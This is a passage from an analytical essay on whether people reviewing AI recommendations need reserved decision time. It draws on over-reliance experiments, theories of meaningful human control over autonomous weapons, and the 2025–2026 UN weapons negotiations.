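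*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested waits that depended on how much a participant trusted the AI. When trust was above 8 out of 10, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before making their final decision. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, an "AI is thinking" message delayed the recommendation by ten seconds, which did not help. The study is evidence that an empty pause can help people who trust a system too much. It does not show that a pause after the advice is generally better than one before it, because the two waits addressed opposite problems.

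There is stronger evidence that seeing the advice changes what people do with their time. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the group without advice and the unlabelled group that got more time for doubtful cases both had 25 seconds for questions on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong on these questions, the group without advice answered 61.8% correctly and the unlabelled group 37.5%. Seeing the wrong prediction therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, even with the same decision time. This means R ≥ J is not enough if J is the time the person would need without seeing the recommendation.

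In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) compared people who got help early with people who got it late. The help came from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The 393 participants played members of a city council who had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes; people in a pilot without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for invented content, writing errors and repetition.

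| When the chatbot was available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, the two groups that had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher on their essays than the group that got it late. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but no individual difference between the groups was statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that the benefit of extra time depended on whether people started with the chatbot. The extra 20 minutes added three to four points for those who started alone, about 1.2 points for those who had the chatbot throughout, and 0.7 for those who had it only at the beginning.

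In the 30-minute condition, the early and late groups each had 20 minutes without the chatbot. Yet the early group came up with hardly any more arguments of its own than people who had 10 minutes in total, while the late group came up with almost two more. Early help may have set people's idea of what the essay should contain. But people who had 30 minutes and never got the chatbot wrote essays that were more one-sided than those of people who got it late, even though both groups produced about the same number of arguments.

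Writing an essay is a different task from approving a recommendation, and this score measures the number of arguments rather than whether a decision was right. The study also gives little support for making people think first when time is very short, since the late group did worst with 10 minutes. Swaroop and colleagues found something similar for simpler decisions. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than people who saw it afterwards, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes the two groups' accuracy as similar. Requiring an emergency doctor to record an opinion before seeing the machine's could use up seconds without any benefit.

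In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why it matters what happens during a pause. They argue that fluent answers from AI systems satisfy people's wish for a definite conclusion and so stop them reasoning too early. They distinguish obstacles that only tire the user, such as a slow system or a cluttered screen, from "scaffolded" friction, which gives the user a disagreement to resolve. They propose that several AI models should argue openly, one as devil's advocate, and the user should then decide between them.

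On this theory, a delay alone should do little good, but the pause in *Adjust for Trust* is some evidence against that. The article's data come from software that classified 1,223 research papers by their stance. It classified 67.3% of the papers from early 2026 as pursuing frictionless use and 13.1% as defending human judgement. These figures describe what researchers write about, so they are not evidence that users have surrendered their judgement or that models that argue would restore it.

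Answering first also has critics. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that a person who answers first must still make sense of the machine's output afterwards, by reasoning backwards from its conclusion, and may cling to their own first answer. They present no data, but if they are right, we would expect the apparent loss of good advice in the meal experiment.

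Forcing designs also fail in some settings. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Similarly, in the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved performance on the full task only among people who do enjoy it. If this pattern holds at work, a mandatory pause would most help reviewers who already enjoy effortful thinking.

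Designers can also try to reduce J instead of adding to R. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An insurer could apply this by highlighting the line in a patient's file that conflicts with a proposed refusal. Many designers recommend simpler friction, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests an extra click or a disclaimer at critical points. An extra click would probably become routine for a director who signs fifty refusals at once.

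### Experts who decide quickly

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks, and experienced people may need far less time. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their past decisions at fires and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a familiar kind of situation, thought of an action that suited it, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. On this account, J can be a matter of seconds for an expert, and a rule requiring a longer pause would give the fire more time to spread.

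In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, agreed that quick judgement deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Feeling confident is not one of the conditions. The two psychologists also warn that biases often shape expert intuition, as Rosbach and colleagues note.

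The pathology experiment gives some support to the claim about experts. More than half of the participants had over 15 years of experience, and their unaided estimates were on average less than two percentage points worse with only ten seconds per image. More experienced participants also relied less on the AI, with the measure of reliance falling by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience. But relying less on advice doesn't necessarily mean judging it better, because someone who ignored the AI completely would score zero on that measure and reject its correct estimates along with its errors.

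People who approve a machine's recommendations often don't learn whether they were right, so the second condition isn't met. A fire commander soon sees whether the roof holds, but a medical director at Cigna who wrongly refused a claim would rarely have found out, since the company expected few appeals. Ten thousand such refusals would make a director faster but not necessarily better at spotting mistakes. The first condition also fails if the director never opens the file, because the cues that would reveal a mistake are inside it.

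Experts can also be well prepared for ordinary cases but not for dangerous ones. The pilots of the 737 MAX had trained for a runaway stabilizer, but not for one that came with several misleading alarms. A good recommending system may make this problem worse, because if it handles routine cases correctly, its remaining errors may be in unusual cases with which even experienced reviewers have had little practice. Estimates of J for experts should therefore come from tests on both rare failures and typical cases.

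### Whether the reviewer improves the result

A reviewer may not make the final decisions more accurate, even with plenty of time. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues had already noticed that in earlier studies, people with an AI usually did better than people without one but worse than the AI alone.

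One reason is that people often correct the wrong things. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at a Swiss technical university to predict from short personal profiles how well others had done in a mathematics test. The students could consult estimates from a statistical model or from other people. When they could adjust these estimates, they made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, so they did not protect against the most serious errors. The experiment did not vary the time students had, and it's possible that slower students would have done better, but the profiles contained little that could reveal a large error, however long someone studied them.

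Not every combination loses, even though the average across many experiments is a loss. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, where people had information that the AI lacked, the combined groups scored slightly above the AI and about level with people working alone. The balance may shift as systems improve because, in the equation, a high p leaves the reviewer few errors to catch and many correct recommendations to reject by mistake. If a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who rejects half of its wrong recommendations adds one percentage point of accuracy, but rejecting about 1% of the correct ones would cancel that gain.

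There is little evidence on newer systems. Zhi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was already well behind the strongest models when their study appeared in 2026, and Rosbach and colleagues trained a small detector for a single purpose. Neither study compared people using the AI with the AI working alone. In the essay experiment, people with 30 minutes and continuous access received an average of 6.7 valid arguments from the chatbot, but their essays contained only 4.4, so the chatbot might have scored higher if it had written the essays itself. It is not known whether the same is true of accept-or-reject decisions with current models, or how extra time would affect those decisions.

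The meta-analysis counts against reserved time only if the time is meant to increase overall accuracy. A reviewer can examine a recommendation properly and still be less accurate than the software, just as a careful doctor can be less accurate than a laboratory test. Where the software is more accurate, an employer interested only in accuracy would do better to remove the reviewer than to allow more time. The employer would need another reason to keep the reviewer, such as preventing especially harmful errors or making sure that someone controls the outcome and can answer for it.

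## Does meaningful human control require time at the moment of decision?

An organisation that wants a person to control the outcome might keep a reviewer who does not improve accuracy. According to step 2 of the argument for reserving time, a person who cannot judge a recommendation does not have that control. Campaigners, engineers and philosophers have tried to define meaningful human control, at first for autonomous weapons. If step 2 is right, their definitions should in some way require decision time.

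A thought experiment can show whether a definition of meaningful human control requires decision time. Two officers must each approve or refuse a strike that a program has proposed. They have the same training and the same file, and either could stop the strike by refusing. A sound judgement of the case takes four minutes (J). One officer has 10 minutes of decision time (R), and the other has 3 seconds, enough to read 12 words of the file at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. If the officer with 10 minutes can meet the definition and the officer with 3 seconds cannot, the definition requires decision time, openly or by implication.

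### Conditions from the weapons debate

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm weapons cause. By 2014 the term had become a central theme of United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) proposed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability.

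The word "timely" is ambiguous. It can mean that a judgement came before the decision window closed, which is true of both officers' judgements, or that the person had as long as the judgement needed, which is true only of the unhurried officer.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from how soldiers already control their weapons and proposed three components of meaningful human control: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon has been tested and its operators trained so that control over it is effective.

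None of these components mentions time. Whether they implicitly require it depends on what "having" information means. If a file on the screen counts, both officers have the same information and both pass. If the officer must have read and understood the file, the one with 3 seconds fails. The requirement of an *informed* decision favours the stricter reading, since nobody would call a patient informed after 3 seconds with a consent form. But an army that wanted to show it complied could easily adopt the looser reading, because what the screen displayed is simpler to document than what the officer understood.

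The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons, was more explicit. In a 2014 statement to the UN talks, it set three minimum conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to changes since the attack was planned. The person must take an active mental part in the attack and have enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental harm the attack may cause. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

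The officer with 3 seconds clearly fails the deliberation condition. This condition is also more useful than simply requiring "enough time" because it specifies the questions the person has to consider. An investigator could estimate J by timing trained officers as they answer these questions about realistic cases.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the committee, explained the reasoning in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). He drew on the psychological distinction between automatic reasoning, which is fast and needs little effort, and deliberative reasoning, which is slow and easily disrupted. He then ranked five levels of control:

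1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without any human involvement.

Sharkey rejected the limited veto because it leaves the person no room to doubt, and he was wary of simple approval because of automation bias. The committee's condition on deliberation separates the two officers in the thought experiment, but the ranking of control levels alone doesn't, because both are at the level of approval. Choosing from a list of targets gives a person more control than approving a single target, but only if there is time to consider the list.

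A strict time condition also conflicts with common judgments about who controls a weapon. An infantryman who returns fire, or a sailor who shoots at an incoming missile, has no time to deliberate about necessity and incidental harm, yet few people would say that they lack control of their weapons. One possible reply is that J is small in these cases because the threat is obvious and the soldier has trained for it. Another is that somebody deliberated earlier about when to fire. Both replies accept that control doesn't always require a long pause, but the first is compatible with requiring R ≥ J.

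### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the most influential theoretical account. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain how people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have brought about anything else. In one of their examples, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have forced the car to the right. She lacked *regulative control*, the power to make the car go left instead, but she still guided it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control* and argue that responsibility requires this kind of control.

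Guidance control requires that the process leading to an action be the person's own and that it respond to reasons. To test for responsiveness, one keeps the process fixed and imagines different reasons. Through this process, the person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and in at least one possible situation, a good reason to act otherwise must lead the person to do so.

Both officers have the formal power to refuse, but they decide by different processes. The hurried officer glances at the screen and confirms. This process might well lead to a refusal if the picture showed an ambulance, but not if the third page of the file revealed that the suspect's phone had changed hands. The hurried officer therefore responds only to reasons that are visible at a glance, while the officer with 10 minutes can also respond to reasons that take longer to find. Fischer and Ravizza's theory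 includes no minimum time, but under it the officers differ whenever the relevant reasons take longer than 3 seconds to find.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven changed what has to respond to reasons. In their account it is the whole arrangement of people, devices and institutions rather than one person's process of decision. They set two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate as follows:

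- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects lead back to a proper moral and technical understanding on the part of at least one relevant person who designs or interacts with it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature. Similarly, someone who accepts every new job that pays more, whatever the work, tracks money.

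One way to put a number on tracking is to take the share of cases in which the action goes ahead when the reasons favour it, and subtract the share in which it goes ahead when they do not. For a decider, the shares of right recommendations accepted (a) and wrong ones rejected (r) give

tracking by the decider = a − (1 − r) = a + r − 1

Someone who approves everything accepts every right recommendation (a = 1) but rejects no wrong ones (r = 0), so they score zero. Rastogi and colleagues found that r rose from 48% to 67% when people had more time. If people accept 90% of the right recommendations however long they have, that rise would lift the score from 0.38 to 0.57.

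The condition, however, applies to the whole system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program proposes a strike in 95% of the cases where the reasons favour one and in 5% of the cases where they do not. If the officer approves everything, the system as a whole scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Now suppose that a longer window lets the officer reject half of the wrong proposals, at the cost of rejecting 3% of the right ones. The score becomes

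0.95 × 0.97 − 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

When the officer deliberates, the number of wrongful strikes halves, but the system tracks the reasons about equally well either way. The definition of tracking does not specify how to weigh wrongful strikes against missed ones.

A defender of the theory could answer that a program with a good record may still not respond to *moral* reasons. It may respond to patterns of phone use that usually accompany membership of an armed group, and when someone inherits a phone, the pattern may be present without the membership. The program also cannot respond to reasons it has no data about, such as whether the expected harm to bystanders is excessive. Tracking therefore requires decision time only in cases where the system depends on the officer to notice a relevant reason, because the officer needs time to do so.

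Tracing does not distinguish between the officers, because both have the same training and so understand the system equally well. Even if neither understood it, a designer's understanding could satisfy the condition, which requires only one relevant person. This breadth is useful to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who wanted an account that could also cover systems with no operator at the moment of action. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while the person who approves its recommendations controls very little. Step 2 is about that person, so the theory neither confirms nor refutes it.

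### Matching responsibility to ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted to make tracking and tracing usable for engineers. They are researchers in engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, mostly at Delft, and they arrived at four properties through group discussion. The properties are therefore proposals, not findings from tests of working systems:

1. People explicitly define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the AI stays within them.
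2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations, so that they are not working from conflicting pictures of the situation.
3. The responsibility given to a person is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and what people who are aware of their moral responsibility do.

The requirement to match responsibility with ability and authority applies most directly to decision time. The two officers have equal skill and equal authority, since either can refuse, but only the officer with 10 minutes is able to judge the case. Ability here has to mean what a person can actually do in the situation, not just skill, because the requirement is meant to stop organisations from holding people responsible for what they could not control.

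One scenario in the article involves a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver can take their hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car flashes a message and sounds an alarm. The driver has complete authority, because the car gives up control on request, but their ability depends on how much warning the alarm gives. Someone who has watched an uneventful road for two hours has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and steer. If the car allows 3 seconds for this, hardly any of W is left for judgement. The manufacturer also advertises the car's autonomy, which could make drivers slower to notice the alarm.

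The other scenario is an automated job interview. A program scores candidates on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and lists those who reach a threshold the employer has set. Neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores. Nobody decides on individual candidates at this stage, so there is no human decision time to measure. The employer could take as long as it liked to choose the threshold, but without an explanation of the scores, more time would not help it judge whether a particular rejection was fair.

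An employer could meet the requirement by giving the hurried officer more time, so that the officer's ability matches the responsibility. It could instead keep the 3 seconds and reduce the officer's responsibility, for example by assigning it to the commander who set the pace. The requirement therefore still allows a decision that the officer could not judge, as long as the officer is not blamed for it.

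The property about the system's domain comes closer to a time limit. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a system should operate only within the limits of what both the human and the AI can do, and of what is morally acceptable. If the system's design relies on the officer's judgement, a case that takes four minutes to judge falls outside its domain when the officer has only three seconds. The designers would then have to allow more time or stop the system from proposing such strikes. The article mentions that its two scenarios differ in their time constraints, but none of the four properties explicitly mentions time.

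### Speed and moral agency

Liu and Xu do include time in their chapter's definition of meaningful human control, which is the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes" to influence AI systems. They credit the idea to a 2019 paper by Boardman and Butcher. Under this definition, the officer with 3 seconds lacks meaningful control, because the choice has to be informed as well as early enough to have an effect. The chapter does not explain how to tell whether a timeframe is adequate.

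Liu and Xu also propose dividing decisions by risk. AI could decide routine matters alone, such as data entry. For moderately risky tasks, such as content moderation, it could propose decisions under mandatory human supervision. For autonomous weapons or surgical robots, it should only provide support, and people should make the final decision. They add that this authority must be effective, so diagnostic software, for example, must accept a doctor's correction. These conditions cover who decides and whether the decision takes effect. An army could meet them by giving an officer a working "refuse" button and 3 seconds to press it, unless it also applied the definition's requirement of an adequate timeframe.

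Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that any list of conditions would be enough. In *The (Im)possibility of Meaningful Human Control for Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), she argued that people who operate a digital weapon system adapt to its pace and to how it presents the world. Armies value such systems partly for their speed, but a moral agent needs room to hesitate, to doubt the categories on the screen and to recognise the target as a human being. As the system speeds up, the operator loses that room and ends up just passing signals along.

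On her account, the officer with 3 seconds has lost the space for moral agency. She would presumably worry about the officer with 10 minutes too, because the software has already labelled the person a target and presents the information in a format that encourages some questions and leaves out others, so more time would be necessary but might not be enough.

Schwarz's argument is philosophical and does not rest on measurements of operators. The experiments on advice give some support to part of it, because people who saw a wrong prediction made more mistakes than people who had the same decision time but did not see it. However, the experiments are weak evidence about moral agency as Schwarz understands it, because they measured accuracy, and a person could identify every target correctly without ever hesitating over whether to kill.

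Her argument is also hard to limit to automated systems. Soldiers in earlier wars fired on map coordinates that other people had chosen, and military training has long aimed to reduce hesitation. If they too lacked moral agency, the problem is older than AI, and giving operators more time with the software would solve only part of it. Critics of automated targeting would then have to argue that it makes the problem worse, perhaps because one system can produce many more targets than a human staff could.

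### Whether time is a separate condition

The accounts divide over the two officers as follows.

| Account | Clause that matters for the test | Does it separate the officers? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Timely human judgement | Only if "timely" means long enough |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decision | Yes, if the officer must have understood the file |
| Robot arms control committee, Sharkey | Sufficient time to deliberate | Yes |
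| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking of relevant reasons | Only if some reasons reach the system through the officer alone |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Responsibility in proportion to ability | Yes, but less responsibility would also comply |
| Liu and Xu | Informed choices within adequate timeframes | Yes |
| Schwarz | Room for moral agency | Yes, though 10 minutes may not be enough |

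Most of these accounts can distinguish between the officers, but several do so through a requirement other than time, such as being informed or able. This suggests that time may be a means to ability rather than a separate requirement for meaningful control.

Philosophers distinguish between a general ability and the ability to do something on a particular occasion. A pianist on a train with no piano still has the general ability to play, but cannot play there. Similarly, the two officers have the same general ability to judge targets, but the hurried one cannot exercise it on this occasion. In this sense, ability always involves time, because to say that someone can judge a case is to say that they can do it within some period.

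Better presentation or expertise can also reduce the time an officer needs. If designers put the decisive fact in the first line of the file, J may fall from four minutes to two seconds, and an officer with three seconds can then judge the case. An expert who recognises the situation at once may not need the redesign. If time were a separate condition with a fixed minimum, both officers would still lack control, which seems wrong. The requirement is that R ≥ J, and an organisation can meet it by increasing R or reducing J.

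It is simpler to count time among the things that ability depends on, along with sleep and light, than to treat it as a separate condition of control. One argument for treating it separately is that the two officers in the thought experiment have the same information, training and authority, and differ in control only because one has less time. But the same method would make anything that can interfere with judgement a separate condition. Sleep would be one if both officers had 10 minutes but one had been kept awake for three days, and light would be one if the lights were off in one officer's room.

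The better argument for naming time as a condition is practical. Even if time is only part of ability, organisations are more likely to overlook it when a list of conditions doesn't name it. An inspector can check training certificates, read the screen and confirm that the "refuse" button works without visiting on a busy day. An arrangement can pass all these checks and still leave 3 seconds per case, because workload changes R without changing anything the inspector looked at. Buying a faster system is less likely to directly deprive people of sleep or light in this way.

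Step 2 holds only in a narrower form. A decider for whom R is less than J does not control the outcome through their own judgement of the case. The decider may still have some control by catching obvious errors, and the system as a whole may respond to human reasons through its designers or through instructions a commander gave in advance. None of the accounts requires anyone to guarantee the time, so the case for reserved time needs a further reason, such as the freedom of the decider or of the affected person.

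### The UN weapons talks

Governments have been negotiating over similar conditions in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

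During the 2025 discussions, the group's chair asked which contextual factors should determine the "necessary amount and timing" of human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He also asked whether people could exercise control more indirectly, such as before the weapon selects a target. Article 36 (2025) welcomed several elements of the draft at that stage, including informed moral and legal assessments and limits on the duration of an operation.

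The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects. They should also try to reduce automation bias. Two of the draft's measures on human control refer to time. One is a limit on the operation's duration, alongside limits on its area, types of target and number of engagements. The other is that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy or disable itself.

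Neither a limit on duration nor timely deactivation gives anyone time to deliberate. A limit on duration restricts how long the weapon may operate after a person has launched it. The judgement behind the launch can go out of date during that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A shorter operation reduces this risk but adds no time before the launch. In the formula, timely deactivation keeps the decision window open for longer and makes *x* smaller, but the operator may still not have long enough to work out whether to deactivate the weapon.

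The requirement that a human assess the legal obligations comes closest to implying that the human needs time to decide, because assessing whether a strike is proportionate takes time. But states can still decide what counts as an assessment, just as they can decide what counts as an informed decision under Horowitz and Scharre's list.

The group's definition of the weapons matters as much as the conditions. The December draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. On the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the final wording depends on what a system "is capable of", according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. A weapon that could attack by itself would therefore fall under the definition even if an officer currently approves each strike. A program that only produces lists of targets for people to attack,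 as +972's sources described Lavender, would apparently not. So even an explicit rule on time to deliberate might not have covered Lavender, the case that has drawn most attention to the problem.

In August 2026, the ICRC urged states to keep the draft's detailed measures on human judgement and control and its requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Negotiators left the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening session, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They agreed on a final report in the early hours of 5 September.

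The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version dropped the references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These deletions may affect decision time indirectly. An officer needs longer to judge a system whose behaviour nobody can explain, so J may rise if systems don't have to be explainable. Without the reference to ethical considerations, a government can also claim that the officer has less to think about. Human Rights Watch's summary does not mention a minimum time for deliberation. Neither does the chair's account of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed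 in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Several governments also made clear that they take "control" to require little. Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment do not create new legal standards or call for constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

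The American position matches US policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for that judgment. It again limits the operation, by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe that fits the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further input from the operator. The directive also treats a shortage of decision time as a reason for lighter review, since the weapons it exempts from a special review by senior officials include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

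The parties held their five-day review conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, but the conference did not agree. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that it gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. The experts could still add a condition on time to deliberate, but they would need the agreement of the governments that removed explainability from the text in September.

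## Can control arranged in advance replace time at the moment?

Step 2 faces a serious objection even in its narrower form. An officer with 3 seconds may not control a strike by judging the case, but someone else may have controlled it weeks earlier by deciding what the system was allowed to do, where and for how long. If that person had time to think, it isn't obvious why anyone needs time when the system acts. An engineer who sets the pressure at which a safety valve opens, for example, doesn't have to be there when it opens.

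*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, in which a person controls the system before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, in which the person controls it during the problem, for example by taking over a drone remotely. Prior control allows more time to deliberate, but the planner knows less about the circumstances than a person acting in real time, who has up-to-date information but may have no time to think about it. The paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible during planning and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

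In one of their designs for drone surveillance, a person decides before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. In another, a person monitors the flight and takes over if civilians appear. The rule requires no decision time during the flight, but it works only if the drone can recognise civilians and the planners were right to put privacy ahead of a closer look.

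According to van Diggelen and colleagues, a machine may carry out moral decisions people have already made but must not make its own. A guided torpedo that hits its target only carries out a decision. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is a harder case, because the planners have left open what counts as a threat. The researchers concede that they cannot draw a clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one.

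They also had eight soldiers try out a search-and-rescue mission with robots in virtual reality. Some did not want to exercise control by approving many of the robots' activities, which favours control arranged in advance. But they said that missions seldom go exactly as planned, and that they felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight.

### Advance control directives

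Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes recording such decisions in an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive to specify which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for anyone to intervene.

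Devitt reasons that training can speed up habitual responses but not careful reflection, so commanders should reflect when nothing is urgent. They would plan in simulations that run at a human pace. A simulated cyber-defence system would run slowly enough for the commander to examine each decision, while a simulated undersea surveillance vehicle, which seldom acts, would run faster than in real life. Lawyers, technical specialists and decision scientists would help assess the scenarios. The resulting directive would describe the system, the conditions it is meant for, its permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The system would also have to keep records for later review.

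A signature alone would not be enough. Devitt compares the signature to a patient's consent, which is valid only if the patient has the relevant information. The commander therefore needs time to decide whether to sign the directive. In the formula, W now begins when planners propose the mission and ends when nobody can change the system's instructions any more. J also grows, because the commander has to judge a range of possible situations. A commander who gets a long directive ten minutes before launch is hardly better able to make an informed decision than a medical director with fifty refusals to sign.

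Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record, with a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations about future care rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will keep to the agreement. This addresses the problem of patients' changing wishes but not that of unexpected situations. In a situation the planners failed to imagine, a machine that never departs from the plan may do worse than a doctor who notices that the directive doesn't fit.

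### Wood's argument

Wood (2026) defends prior control in a stronger form. He argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch, an arrangement known as having the human off the loop. His argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. *Machines do not decide anything.* They turn inputs into outputs, sometimes with an element of chance. What matters for control is whether those outputs follow from human choices.
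2. *People control a machine that extends their will.* To use it in this way, they must understand it well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do, and they must know how to narrow the range of possible outcomes.
3. *They can narrow that range before launch.* They can limit the weapon's ammunition, range, area and operating time, and set the criteria by which it selects targets.
4. *The remaining uncertainty does not remove control.* A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot be sure that there are no civilians inside, but still controls the grenade.
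5. *None of this requires supervision after launch.* A system with no human in or on the loop can therefore be under meaningful human control.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. The commander can also require all its sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He argues that control requires people only in the policy loop.

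The claim that machines do not decide adds little to the argument, because calling a weapon's behaviour a "process" does not put anyone in control if nobody can foresee what it will hit. The argument depends on foresight, and the comparison with a grenade overstates how much foresight the user of an autonomous weapon has. A grenade explodes seconds after a soldier throws it, and soldiers know how it can go wrong. An autonomous weapon may operate for hours and make a kind of mistake that its user never considered.

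Wood's standard of reasonable foresight would exclude such a weapon. But he also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, though not of where the bullets land, and is merely using that control negligently. This is a weak sense of control, and it is not enough if the outcome must respond to human reasons.

Wood is much less favourable to systems that make recommendations. He distinguishes extending one's will through a machine from offloading one's will onto it, and his main example of offloading is software that supports military decisions. He argues that a person who defers to the software's recommendations is no longer making a moral choice, even if they press the button. Because the recommendation comes first, it frames the person's later thinking. Experiments by Rastogi and colleagues support this point about framing.

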